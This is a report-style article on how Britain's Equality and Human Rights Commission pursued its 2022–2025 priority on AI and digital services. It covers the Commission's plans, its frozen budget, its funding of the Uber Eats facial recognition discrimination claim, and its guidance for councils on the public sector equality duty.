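# The Equality and Human Rights Commission's digital and AI priority, 2022 to 2025

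## The priority and what the Commission promised

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the public body that enforces equality law in Great Britain. One of the six priorities in its strategic plan for April 2022 to March 2025 was "addressing the equality and human rights impact of digital services and artificial intelligence" (the AI priority). This priority covered abuse on social media, public services that had moved online, software that sorts job applications, and the AI rules that governments were then drafting. A strategic plan is general, so the Commission also publishes an annual business plan listing the activities it intends to carry out.

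### The Commission and the law it enforces

Parliament created the Commission through the Equality Act 2006. In *Appendix 5 Equality and Human Rights Commission*, the Commission describes itself as a regulator of employers and service providers in the private, public and charitable sectors, and says that campaigning is not its job. It is also Britain's UN-accredited national human rights institution and reports on the country's human rights record. In Scotland, its human rights powers cover only matters reserved to the UK Parliament.

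The Commission can investigate an organisation that it suspects of discrimination. Under section 28 of the 2006 Act, it can pay for a person's discrimination case (*Equality in AI*, by the law firm Slaughter and May). Under section 23, it can sign a legally binding agreement with an organisation that may have broken the law, then check that the organisation changes its practices. It was monitoring 28 of these agreements in the summer of 2021, according to its newsletter, *August news from the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2021). Its human rights powers are weaker. It can hold an inquiry or ask a court to review a public body's decision, but it cannot fund a claim that rests on the Human Rights Act alone.

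Most of the Commission's enforcement work rests on the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination on the basis of nine "protected characteristics": race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot. Under section 19 of the Act, it occurs when an organisation applies the same rule or practice to everyone, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Acas, the public advisory body on workplace disputes, points out that indirect discrimination can be unintentional.

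Most of the legal worry about algorithms concerns indirect discrimination. Suppose a company trains software on ten years of its own hiring records, after removing every name and every mention of sex or race. Its managers tended to turn down people with a long gap in their employment, so the software learns to give such people low scores. For the next job, 100 men and 100 women apply. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have a long gap, many of the women because they took time off to raise children. The software rejects everyone with a gap and passes 90 men and 60 women. Women are four times as likely to be rejected, even though the records didn't mention sex, because they are more likely to have a long gap. Unless the company can justify scoring people on gaps, it has probably broken the law.

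In an article on PoliticsHome, the Commission warned that recruitment algorithms trained mostly on men's CVs can discriminate against women, who might then never see advertisements for jobs in science or engineering. It added that most employers do not discriminate on purpose but could still face claims.

Public bodies must also comply with the public sector equality duty. When they make decisions, they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. A council that buys software to pick out suspicious benefit claims, for example, must consider who could be disadvantaged before it starts using the software. The duty is useful to a regulator of AI because it does not depend on a victim coming forward. Marcial Boo, the Commission's chief executive at the time, made the related point that people may not know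 how organisations use AI to make decisions about them.

The Commission used the term "AI" broadly. In *Artificial intelligence in public services*, guidance first issued in 2022, it applied the term to many sorts of machine learning and automated decision-making.

### How AI became a priority

Under section 4 of the *Equality Act 2006*, the Commission must prepare a plan showing its activities, an expected timetable for each, and its priorities. It must review the plan at least every three years and consult before doing so. The plan for 2019 to 2022 had three broad goals, none of which mentioned AI. Equally Ours lists them in *Equality and Human Rights Commission report* as removing barriers to people's life chances, strengthening the foundations of an equal society, and protecting people in the most vulnerable situations.

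The consultation on the next plan ran from 16 August to 30 September 2021. AI was in the draft from the start, so the public did not put it on the agenda, though respondents may have helped to keep it there. Eight days after the consultation opened, the journalist Hannah Shewan Stevens (2021) listed AI's effect on equality among the draft's highlights in *The Equality and Human Rights Commission Wants Your Insights*. At least one large respondent, CIPD (2021), the professional body for human resources staff, did not mention AI, although its members do much of the country's hiring. Its six-page letter covered pay gaps, flexible working, domestic abuse, the menopause and bereavement. Other respondents may have discussed AI at length.

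The Commission had also taken advice from PUBLIC, a consultancy that worked with its strategy team and AI working group in 2021. According to PUBLIC's *Navigating equality and human rights in the age of AI*, the consultants reviewed more than 45 sources, assessed more than 25 possible uses of AI to find those where the Commission could do most, and mapped over 50 organisations it might work with. They then produced a "theory of change", a chart of how the Commission's powers might lead to the results it wanted. PUBLIC describes its recommendations, which focused on four priority uses, as a "pivotal component" of the strategic plan. PUBLIC's account is promotional, and it doesn't name the four uses or give the month in which the firm reported. The advice may well have shaped the programme, but it is unclear whether it influenced the choice of AI as a priority.

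The Commission published the finished plan on 31 March 2022. Its six priorities were equality in a changing workplace; equality for children and young people; rights and equality in health and social care; the impact of digital services and AI; good relations between groups; and an effective legal framework for equality and human rights. In its launch statement, the EHRC led with AI and wrote that it would examine the implications of a digital society for people's rights "for the first time". This slightly overstated the novelty of the work, since one of its first-year tasks was to follow up an earlier inquiry into the treatment of disabled defendants, focusing on video links to court. Kishwer Falkner, the Commission's chair, promised to be "fearless" in using its powers against unlawful discrimination.

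The Commission gave its reasons for choosing AI in only a few lines, which it repeated on its web page *Addressing the equality and human rights impact of digital services*. It said that as services go digital, people who cannot use them risk exclusion, and that algorithms are changing how organisations recruit, make decisions and provide services, with risks as well as benefits. In another passage of the plan, which the National Pensioners Convention (NPC) reproduced in *EHRC - Strategic plan*, the Commission said more specifically that badly designed technology could build discrimination into decisions and cut off older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities from information and services. It cited no figures for how often any of this happened. It could hardly have done so in 2022, and part of the priority's purpose was to find out.

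The plan then set four results for the three years, which the lawyer Tom Whittaker quotes in full in *AI's impact on equality and human rights*:

- fewer barriers to digital services for people with protected characteristics
- public understanding of how the Equality Act applies to automated decisions, and of how to find and challenge algorithmic bias
- better understanding of how the Human Rights Act applies to privacy, surveillance and the use of data
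- changes to the law to keep up with new technology

To achieve this, the Commission promised to issue guidance, support service providers, work with employers on AI in recruitment, join with expert bodies to challenge discrimination, and advise on gaps in the law. It set no dates for these actions and left the timetable to the business plans.

### The four aims

In its business plan for 2022/23, the EHRC (2022) recast the priority as four aims, each with a list of actions and a "change we will influence".

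The Commission's first promise was to tackle online bullying, discrimination and abuse of people with protected characteristics while safeguarding freedom of expression. It planned to advise governments, together with other regulators, on how to regulate social media and search engines, and to take legal action "where appropriate". It wanted people to be able to join online discussions without risk of harm and to get redress for unlawful abuse.

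The priority also covered digital exclusion, which occurs when someone cannot use a service that an organisation offers online. As more essential services moved online, the Commission wanted them to stay open to everyone, especially older and disabled people. It promised to follow up its inquiry into criminal justice to see how the growing use of video links affected disabled defendants, advise on ways to protect older and disabled users, and take legal action where appropriate.

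The wording on employment was more combative. The heading began "Take legal action", and the purpose was to keep AI from biasing decisions or violating human rights when employers hire and manage staff. The actions listed under it were milder. The Commission would use its regulatory powers with employers and their regulators to see that recruiters used AI fairly, and would go to court where appropriate. It aimed to improve the regulation of AI and reduce the risk of discrimination against employees and applicants.

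The last aim was to build equality and human rights into the rules for AI and digital technology. The Commission said it would use its powers over the public sector equality duty to spread good practice in the design of AI for public services. It would also agree joint standards or memoranda of understanding with other regulators. Finally, it would monitor local authorities' compliance with the duty when they used AI, and use its enforcement powers "when standards are not met". It hoped that better regulation would lead to less discrimination and fewer breaches of human rights.

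The promise about councils was the firmest because it tied enforcement to whether a council met the standards. Anyone who learned that a council had fallen short could ask what the Commission had done about it, since the promise applied "when standards are not met". The promise to go to court "where appropriate" left that decision entirely to the Commission.

The four aims do not quite match the strategic plan they were supposed to carry out. Online harms do not appear in the strategic plan's lists of results and actions for AI. In the strategic plan, the Commission promised to clarify how the Human Rights Act applies to privacy, surveillance and data, but no action in the 2022/23 business plan directly addressed this. The emphasis on legal action was also new, since the strategic plan had referred only to "working with employers" on AI in recruitment.

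### How the business plans changed

For 2023/24 the EHRC kept all four aims but grouped the work under them by method: gathering evidence, influencing standards, ensuring compliance and enforcing the law. It also replaced each "change we will influence" with a "long-term goal". The content was much the same, but because the goals were long-term, they could not be counted as missed when the year ended in March 2024.

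The promise about councils changed most, from enforcing where they fall short to considering whether to enforce. The Commission now said it would follow up its earlier work on local authorities' use of AI to promote its findings, "consider enforcement work" and look for opportunities to develop resources for councils. It could keep this promise without taking any enforcement action. The new wording may simply reflect the stage the work had reached. *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination* had announced in September 2022 that the Commission would start work with around 30 local authorities that October, so follow-up was the natural next step by the spring of 2023, and a regulator has to consider a case before it brings one.

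The recruitment commitment changed in a similar way. The heading still began "Take legal action", and the list still included legal action where appropriate. But the Commission dropped its undertaking to use regulatory powers with employers and instead planned research on AI in recruitment "to shape options for further activity". It is reasonable for a regulator to find out how employers use a technology before taking action against them. Still, the change suggests that in 2022 the Commission had promised action in a field it did not yet know well.

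Under digital exclusion, the Commission dropped legal action and the video-link follow-up from its plans and added more practical tasks. It would work with the Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, to enforce the rules on accessible public sector websites. It would also write material for small businesses on adjustments for disabled staff in hybrid work, and support the Welsh standards for digital public services. Its commitments on online harms, by contrast, became firmer. The Commission removed the words "where appropriate" from its promise of legal action and named the Online Safety Bill as the bill it would advise on.

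The 2023/24 plan also contained new work. The Commission would analyse the risks of police use of facial recognition, software that compares people's faces with stored images. The previous September, it had said it was exploring how to use its powers to examine "organisations" that used the technology. The new commitment covered only the police, and was to analyse risks rather than use those powers. The Commission would also help the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, develop a tool that tests algorithms for bias, and would try to influence the government's White Paper on AI regulation and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill.

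By the spring of 2024 the Commission was choosing more strictly. It told readers of its newsletter, *News from the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2024), that it had picked activity for 2024/25 that was "achievable" and "realistic", and it divided the year's work into 14 areas. One was "regulating artificial intelligence and tackling digital exclusion". Within it the Commission would focus "predominantly" on four subjects, and the law firm Freeths give the same four in *EHRC & ICO plans for 2024/25*:

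- digital exclusion, particularly of older and disabled people who use local services
- AI in recruitment
- solutions to bias and discrimination in AI systems
- police use of facial recognition

Online harms were no longer part of the AI work, and freedom of expression had become a separate area. Councils were still included, but as providers of services that people might be unable to access. The Commission's firmest promise in 2022 had concerned councils' use of algorithms, which was not among the four subjects. The work narrowed partly because the Commission's budget was flat. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* reports that the Commission admitted in 2024 that it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it wished.

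### Which promises could be checked

Several of the Commission's promises named a product or an event, so an outsider can check whether it kept them. They covered monitoring of councils, research on recruitment, analysis of police facial recognition, a bias-testing tool, memoranda with other regulators, advice on named bills and, in the strategic plan, guidance on automated decisions. These are mostly promises of activity, though. A memorandum between two regulators is easy to verify, but it may make no difference to anyone who applies for a job.

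It is much harder to hold the Commission to its promises of legal action. It gave no number of cases and no test for when a case would be appropriate, so one case in three years would have satisfied the wording, and arguably so would none. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a regulator cannot know in advance which victims will come forward or how strong their evidence will be. But the Commission could have committed to something within its control, such as examining the systems of a set number of employers.

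Nobody could have checked most of the intended results. The Commission set no measure for "Essential services are available to all" or for a reduction in discrimination by AI, and it had no starting figure for the latter. Changes to the law are visible, but they depend on Parliament, and a new statute would not show that the Commission's advice had brought it about. It was also difficult to judge the Commission against its first business plan because it updated the plan every quarter, so the promises listed at the end of the year may have differed from those at the beginning.

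## Money and staff for the AI work

The clearest figures for the Commission's spending and staffing on AI come from a written parliamentary answer of 16 June 2023. The questioner asked how much each equality regulator had spent on regulating AI, and how many of its staff worked wholly or partly on it. The minister Maria Caulfield (2023), in *Government Equalities Office*, replied that the Commission had spent about £160,000 directly on AI in 2022/23, excluding staff costs, and that 20 to 25 people worked on it part of the time. She gave no number for people working wholly on AI, so there were probably none. She described the 20 to 25 as "considering how AI affects their area of focus", which suggests they were lawyers and policy staff who came across AI in other work.

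### AI's share of spending

The EHRC (2023) reported total spending of £17.636 million in 2022/23, so the £160,000 was 0.9% of the total. The true share was higher, because the £160,000 excludes staff costs, which made up 80% of the Commission's spending.

With staff time added to direct spending, the AI work might have cost roughly £0.29 million to £0.98 million, or 1.7% to 5.6% of what the Commission spent. Staff costs of £14.156 million for 216 full-time equivalents average about £65,500 each. If 20 people gave AI a tenth of their time, that would equal two full-time posts, or £131,000. If 25 people gave it half their time, that would equal 12.5 posts, or £819,000. The 10% and 50% are assumptions, since Caulfield did not say how much time people gave. The estimate also omits any share of rent and IT. The whole priority must have cost more, because it also included digital exclusion and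 online abuse.

The 2022/23 accounts don't show how much the Commission spent on AI, because they divide spending by department. The chief operating officer's network spent £7.9 million, regulation £5.4 million, and strategy and policy £4.1 million. A lawyer working on facial recognition and a lawyer working on pregnancy discrimination would both appear under regulation. The Commission must have had some way of tracing its AI costs, though, because it gave the minister a figure.

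The Commission's "external spend" that year was £675,000, mostly for barristers' advice and publishing reports. If the £160,000 of direct AI spending all fell under that heading, AI took nearly a quarter of it, more than an equal share for one of six priorities.

Fewer figures are available for the next two years, and no minister appears to have given a comparable answer about AI since. The EHRC spent £17.692 million in 2023/24, almost exactly what it had spent the year before (EHRC, 2024). Its external spend fell to £544,000. It ended the year with about 204 full-time equivalent staff, 12 fewer than in March 2023, because it had left some vacancies unfilled to stay within budget. Its business plan for that year added police facial recognition and the bias-testing tool to the AI work. In the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025* (2025), the chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, described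 resources as "increasingly constrained".

### A budget fixed in 2012

A financial review in 2012 concluded that the Commission needed £17.1 million in 2012/13 to carry out its basic statutory functions. Its baseline budget was still £17.1 million in 2023/24. On 4 February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, Falkner's successor as chair, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the freeze had continued, although she expected a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

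The Cabinet Office, which funded the Commission, topped up its baseline budget. The Commission used an extra £550,000 in 2022/23 and received an extra £800,000 in 2023/24, but the money came late. The letter confirming the 2022/23 budget arrived at the start of March 2023, four weeks before the financial year ended, and the Cabinet Office agreed the next year's top-up in February 2024. Money that arrives so late in the year is hard to use for hiring a specialist or commissioning research.

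Between 2017/18 and 2023/24, the Commission's total spending stayed flat, but its spending on staff and commissioners rose from £10.6 million to £14.7 million while its purchases of goods and services fell from £7.6 million to £3.0 million. Part of that fall reflects a change in the accounting rules for office leases. The Commission says outside spending has fallen in recent years because its own staff were doing more of the work. Spending on research and policy development, which is especially relevant to a new subject like AI, dropped from £475,000 in 2021/22 to £78,000 in 2022/23, the first year of the AI priority.

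The Commission overstated how much inflation had reduced its budget. In the 2022/23 report, it calculated that £17.1 million in 2012 was equivalent to £22.9 million in current prices, and called this a real-terms reduction of "over 34%". The difference of £5.8 million is 25% of £22.9 million. The 34% is the increase the Commission would have needed to restore the budget's 2012 value. It made the same mistake a year later, when it updated the equivalent sum to £23.7 million and reported a reduction of "over 38%" instead of 28%.

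By 2026 the freeze had cut the Commission's budget by about 32% in real terms, slightly less than the "35% cut over the last 10 years" that Stephenson described to the committee. The Commission calculated that its 2012 budget of £17.1 million was worth £23.7 million in 2023/24, and UK consumer prices rose by roughly 3% a year over the next two years or so. A 35% cut would require the 2012 budget to be worth £26.3 million in 2026, which means prices would have had to rise 11% in that time. The freeze had also lasted more than 13 years, not 10. Stephenson's 35% lies between the two earlier percentages, so it may well have come from the same faulty calculation. A cut of about 32% is still severe for a body whose budget started at the minimum for its legal duties, and Stephenson pointed out that the Commission had since taken on more work, such as enforcing the rules on gender pay gap reporting.

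### What the Commission said it could not do

In its March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, the government decided against creating a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five principles in their own fields. It expected them to publish guidance within 12 months. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe and secure, organisations should be open about how they use them and able to explain the results, the systems should be fair, someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get redress.

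The Commission responded that June. It supported the general approach but thought the White Paper gave too little weight to equality and human rights. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC*, it objected that the government had explicitly mentioned human rights only under fairness and had not mentioned regulators' public sector equality duty. Whittaker's *Regulating AI* reports that the Commission also argued that privacy is a wider right than data protection, because facial recognition could make constant surveillance possible, and that people might struggle to get legal aid to challenge discrimination by AI.

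The Commission said the new responsibilities, including the 12-month deadline, fell outside its business plan, so it had no funds for them. In a press release reproduced in WiredGov's *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023), Falkner said of scaling up the Commission's work, "We cannot do that without government funding", but she did not say how much was needed. The Commission also asked for money for other regulators, including the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates the regulation of online services.

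In February 2024 ministers asked 13 regulators, including the Commission, to explain how they were approaching AI. The Commission published its update on 30 April. It said strong, properly funded regulation was needed to prevent a repeat of the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. The Commission said it would take the five principles into account in the enforcement and advisory work it had already planned, but would not write dedicated guidance on them before its strategic plan ended in March 2025. According to Local Government Lawyer, it said doing more would need "a significant reallocation of our resources", which was not possible within its existing commitments and budget.

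The Commission repeated the complaint in its 2023/24 annual report. It wrote of its work on AI and access to digital services that "we have not received any additional funding to support it" and that it could have a greater impact with more. In the finance pages, it described having to balance AI against its "core duties and responsibilities". AI was one of its six strategic priorities, but this wording suggests that the Commission regarded it as an addition to its main job when money was short.

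By 2026 the Commission was more specific about what it would do with more money. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it would help other regulators to understand equality and human rights, and would look at areas with less oversight, such as social security and the use of AI in criminal justice. It would also look for benefits, such as assistive technology for disabled people. When members asked about bias in AI, she said the Commission was limited more by its capacity than by its powers. It can already examine the data behind a system if it finds signs of discrimination.

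### What the government offered

The UK government set aside £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities. Its *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists the money alongside new guidance on the principles and an advisory service for companies developing AI. The Commission's direct AI spending in 2022/23 was less than 2% of that sum, so even a small share would have made a large difference. On 30 April 2024, the day before the government published its list, the Commission wrote that it had received no additional resources.

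A second fund followed in September 2025. Greenberg, writing for the technology news site Digit, reported that it was worth £2.7 million and would support regulators including those for energy, aviation and nuclear. Much of this money was for regulators to use AI themselves, for example to analyse accident reports. The DRCF received £800,000, apparently from the same fund, for a digital library to help innovators follow the rules (DRCF, 2025). The Commission is not a member of the DRCF, which is made up of Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority.

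The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also funded some work close to the Commission's priority. With the Commission's support, it ran a competition that gave more than £465,000 to projects tackling bias in AI, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The grants went to the winners without passing through the Commission.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that regulators' capacity remained "an ongoing area of concern" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He pointed to the capability fund and to Ofcom's hiring of machine learning engineers. Three weeks earlier, Stephenson had told the committee that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the spending review, but had held no such discussion with the Commission.

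Parliament has equipped Ofcom, the communications regulator, differently for its work on AI. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, said in February 2026 that it employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Those 60 would make up more than a quarter of the Commission's 2024 workforce. But the two bodies do different jobs. Ofcom oversees an estimated 150,000 online services under the Online Safety Act, as well as broadcasting and post, and needs engineers to understand how platforms work. The Commission mostly needs lawyers and investigators. However, it covers employers and service providers across the economy, and it can't easily question a supplier's claim that an algorithm is fair unless someone on its side understands the algorithm.

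### Shortage or choice

The real-terms cut left the Commission with less to spend on everything, but how much of the remainder went to AI was largely its own decision. The two networks that did most of its outward-facing work, regulation, and strategy and policy, cost £9.5 million in 2022/23. AI was one of six named priorities, and an equal sixth of that sum would have been about £1.6 million, well above the top of the illustrative range for AI. The Commission had no obligation to divide its money equally, and much of its work is required by law.

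The Commission decided not to write guidance, citing its budget and its "current strategic commitments", many of which it had chosen itself. Two full-time staff for a year would have cost about £131,000 at the 2022/23 average staff cost, or 0.7% of the Commission's spending. Legal checks and consultation would have added to that. The Commission could still have afforded guidance if it had been willing to drop other work and reassign the staff.

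There were reasonable grounds for that choice. The five principles had no statutory force, and the Commission had already issued guidance on how the public sector equality duty, which is binding law, applies to AI. It may have judged that a second document would help fewer people than a discrimination case or an investigation. The Commission left £208,000 of its 2023/24 budget unspent, more than it had spent directly on AI the year before. But a top-up to that budget came late, so the underspend is weak evidence that the Commission had money to spare for AI.

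At the February 2026 hearing, William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office acknowledged that almost any regulator could use more money. Parliament can judge such a request only if it knows what the money would buy. Lord Alton, the committee's chair, asked Stephenson what more the Commission could do on AI and what it would cost, and she agreed to write to the committee. Falkner had first asked for the funding more than two and a half years earlier.

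## What the Commission did on AI and digital services

The Commission pursued the AI priority mostly through advice and guidance, which organisations do not have to follow. It also monitored public bodies and helped fund a race discrimination claim over facial recognition. It came closest to formal enforcement on the accessibility of public sector websites.

### Online safety

The Commission's work on online harms was mainly advice to Parliament on the Online Safety Bill, which became law in October 2023. The law makes social media companies and search engines responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children. The Commission proposed amendments to protect freedom of expression and privacy. It argued that content moderation features should extend to children and cover every protected characteristic. It asked the government to create an Online Safety Ombudsman and advised Ofcom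 on how to handle new risks.

The Commission says that parliamentarians cited its advice many times, and that the advice led to more emphasis on free expression and to government assurances on privacy. The advice may well have helped, but many other organisations lobbied on the same points, and the Act did not create an ombudsman. The Commission had also promised legal action for people who suffer online abuse, but the AI chapters of its last two annual reports under the plan contain no such case.

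Between May 2023 and March 2024 the Commission also briefed Parliament on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. It warned about the growing use of AI to collect data and make decisions, and asked the government to keep the existing safeguards. The bill lapsed at the 2024 general election.

### Digital exclusion

Public bodies must make their websites and apps usable by disabled people, including blind people who use screen readers. The Government Digital Service monitors the sites, and the Commission enforces the rules. By 2024 the Commission had secured compliance from more than 70 organisations. This is one of the few concrete results under the AI priority, but the count began in 2021, so some of it predates the plan. The Commission did not say how many of these organisations complied only after it threatened or took formal action.

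In 2025 the Commission sent an advice note to GPs in England and Wales. Health organisations had told it that GPs were not always aware of their responsibilities under the public sector equality duty, and the Commission was concerned that some patients could lose access as services moved online. For example, a surgery that takes appointment requests only through an app has to consider patients who cannot use it. According to the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025), the note included practical steps for meeting the duty.

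The Commission also monitored the 42 integrated care boards, which plan local health services in England. It made digital inclusion and the use of AI one of six priorities for this work. By the summer of 2025 only one board was still failing to meet its specific equality duties. Those duties mostly require boards to publish equality information and objectives, so a board could meet them while its patients still struggled with online services.

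In September 2024, the Commission published guidance for employers on supporting disabled staff in hybrid work. It received more than 1,400 views in three weeks.

### The Uber Eats case

The Commission's best-known legal work on AI was its support for Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but the checks later became more frequent. The checks used Microsoft software to decide whether each selfie showed the account holder. In 2021 Uber Eats removed Manjang from the platform, telling him it had found "continued mismatches".

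Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation on 1 October 2021 (Employment Tribunals, *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*). He argued that facial recognition was less likely to accept Black drivers. His union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), said Uber Eats had asked him for so many selfies that the requests amounted to racial harassment.

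To win on indirect discrimination, Manjang had to show that the checks put Black couriers at a disadvantage and that he had experienced that disadvantage himself. Uber could then have tried to justify the checks on safety grounds.

Uber's main defence was that automated verification was not the reason Manjang lost access, as it told Silicon UK (*Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System*). At the tribunal it blamed human error unrelated to his race, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024). If the tribunal had accepted this, Manjang could have lost even if the software was worse at recognising Black faces. Manjang maintained that no human had taken part in his checks. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that he applied to amend his claim three times as Uber revealed more about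 how the checks worked.

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim or make Manjang pay a deposit to continue. After a hearing on 19 May 2022, the judge refused in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022). The tribunal largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. These rulings allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminated. The tribunal had set aside 17 days in November 2024 for the final hearing, but the parties settled in March 2024. Manjang received a payment, and Uber did not admit liability.

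The Commission and the ADCU shared the cost of the case. The Commission used its section 28 power to fund discrimination cases, as it explained in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. It later presented the case as part of its work on AI and employment. However, Manjang's solicitors, Bates Wells, say that the Commission provided the funding in 2021, before the AI priority took effect, so it might have supported him even without that priority.

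The claim was worthwhile for Manjang. Uber had already restored his access to the app, though it never fully explained why. The benefit to other workers is less clear, because the settlement left open whether the software was less accurate for Black people, whether it caused his suspension, and whether Uber could justify using it. A win at the tribunal would not have bound other tribunals, but a reasoned judgment would have shown employers what evidence they needed.

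Claims like this are rare in Britain. Yara Ali-Adib, a Commission solicitor, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (2025) that the main reasons are cost and risk. Claimants must challenge a system they cannot inspect, often with the help of paid technical experts. A multinational can afford to contest every legal point, and claimants who win at an employment tribunal may not recover their costs. Manjang's claim named three Uber companies, one of them Dutch, and was still at a preliminary stage after two and a half years.

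### Job advertising and tools to reduce bias

The Commission also looked into targeted job advertising, in which software chooses who sees an advertisement and may leave women out. It reviewed the evidence, consulted human rights bodies in other countries and read the published policies of several social media platforms and job sites. By September 2024 it was asking a small sample of platforms how they complied with equality standards. It seems to have asked informally, without opening a statutory inquiry. The AI chapter of its next annual report gives no findings from this work.

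The Commission acted as a legal adviser in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the government's competition for projects that tackle bias in AI. The other regulator involved was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The four winning teams worked on health, finance, higher education and recruitment.

The teams needed legal advice because some ways of reducing bias are unlawful. Suppose a developer finds that a hiring tool gives women lower scores and corrects this by adding five points to every woman's score. The scores might look fairer overall, but an employer who used them could be directly discriminating against men. The EHRC advised the teams on whether their methods complied with the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. It says its own staff also learned more about how bias arises. This challenge may have replaced the bias-testing tool in the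 2023/24 business plan, since the same government unit, under a new name, was a partner in it.

### AI in public bodies

In 2020, before the priority began, the Court of Appeal showed how the public sector equality duty applies to AI in *Bridges v South Wales Police*. It ruled that the force had breached the duty while trialling live facial recognition because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. As Ali-Adib explains, a public body cannot excuse a breach by saying that it had no evidence of bias, that the supplier would not share information or that it was only running a trial. However, the duty governs only how a body makes a decision, not what it decides.

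The Commission published its guidance, *Artificial intelligence in public services*, on 1 September 2022. Its checklist, which the EHRC aimed at public bodies in England, works roughly as follows for a council:

1. The council lists the AI it uses or plans to use, including systems that contractors run on its behalf.
2. It gathers evidence on how each system could affect people with each protected characteristic, using its own data, outside research and conversations with staff and residents. It must still consider a characteristic for which it has no data.
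3. It asks whether the system could cause or reduce discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, or affect relations between groups.
4. It decides whether to continue, change or stop the system, and keeps a record of its reasons.
5. It publishes the results, trains its staff and continues to monitor what the system does.

The Commission also recommended that councils write the equality duty into suppliers' contracts and require suppliers to provide the information needed for monitoring. The advice is useful after *Bridges* because a council that cannot get this information may be unable to show that it met the duty.

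The guidance had two gaps. The EHRC excluded breaches of the Human Rights Act, although its strategic plan aimed to improve understanding of how that Act applies to surveillance and data. The EHRC also published the guidance three months before ChatGPT's release, and in February 2026 the main page still listed September 2022 as its last update.

#### The study of councils

The Commission also announced a study of how councils used AI in essential services such as benefit payments, in response to concerns that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as likely fraudsters (*Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence*, EHRC, 2022). According to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*, the study would cover a "cross-section" of 30 councils and other public bodies in England and Scotland. The Commission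 did not explain in its announcement how it would choose them.

The Commission promised initial findings in early 2023, but its annual reports give only the general finding that public authorities needed practical guidance on considering equality when they buy AI. The Commission does not say how many of the bodies used AI, how many had assessed its effect on equality, or whether any system had wrongly flagged families. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, gives a little more detail in *Responsibly buying AI*, the procurement guide that grew out of this work. Drawing on the partners' research and other surveys, the LGA wrote that staff needed help to question suppliers, understand the risks before buying, and write contracts that let them track a product's effects.

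The Commission went much further in a separate review of how 97 councils were meeting the equality duty in general. It reported that about 16% were doing well and about a quarter fell below expectations, then pressed the 25 weakest to improve until none remained non-compliant. That review was easier to carry out because anyone can check whether a council has published its equality objectives, whereas judging whether a council properly considered equality before buying an algorithm requires examining the decision itself. Even so, the Commission could have published basic figures from the AI study without naming any council.

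The Commission followed up the AI study with a webinar for more than 60 people and a series of guides. Its annual reports mention no enforcement action against any of the bodies it studied.

#### The ten-step guide and the case studies

In September 2024 the Commission published three sets of material, announced in its *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies*. The main one was a ten-step guide to considering equality in any new policy, including a decision to use AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog issues guides on considering equality in policy making* lists the steps. A public body defines its proposal, gathers evidence, plans how to monitor the effects and presents its findings to the decision-makers. In the last three steps, which follow the decision, the body collects evidence of the actual effects, updates its assessment and takes it back to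 the decision-makers. These later steps suit AI well because bias may emerge only once a system is in use.

The second was *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), guidance that the Commission revised with the ICO. In it, the Commission explained that data protection law does not stop public bodies from using data on protected characteristics to look for discrimination, and warned about "proxy data" such as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnicity. The guidance includes a case study of the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used predictive software and wrongly accused as many as 26,000 people of child benefit fraud over six years.

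By March 2025, the Commission had also published six case studies of good practice by councils. One is about Camden Council in London, which wrote a "data charter" with residents in 2021 to govern its use of data. *Data charter and AI technologies*, a summary by Socitm, an association of public sector technology staff, reports that Camden published examples of how it used data and AI that year but received little feedback. The council concluded that many people could not easily use the information, especially disabled people, older people and those who did not speak English.

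Camden then asked residents to help revise the charter. In early 2023 about 20 of them attended three day-long sessions and discussed real uses of data and AI, according to Camden Council's *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023). The council produced versions in large print and Easy Read, which uses simple words and pictures. It worked with the Alan Turing Institute to make short animations about machine learning and data matching, and used printed material and public events to reach people without internet access.

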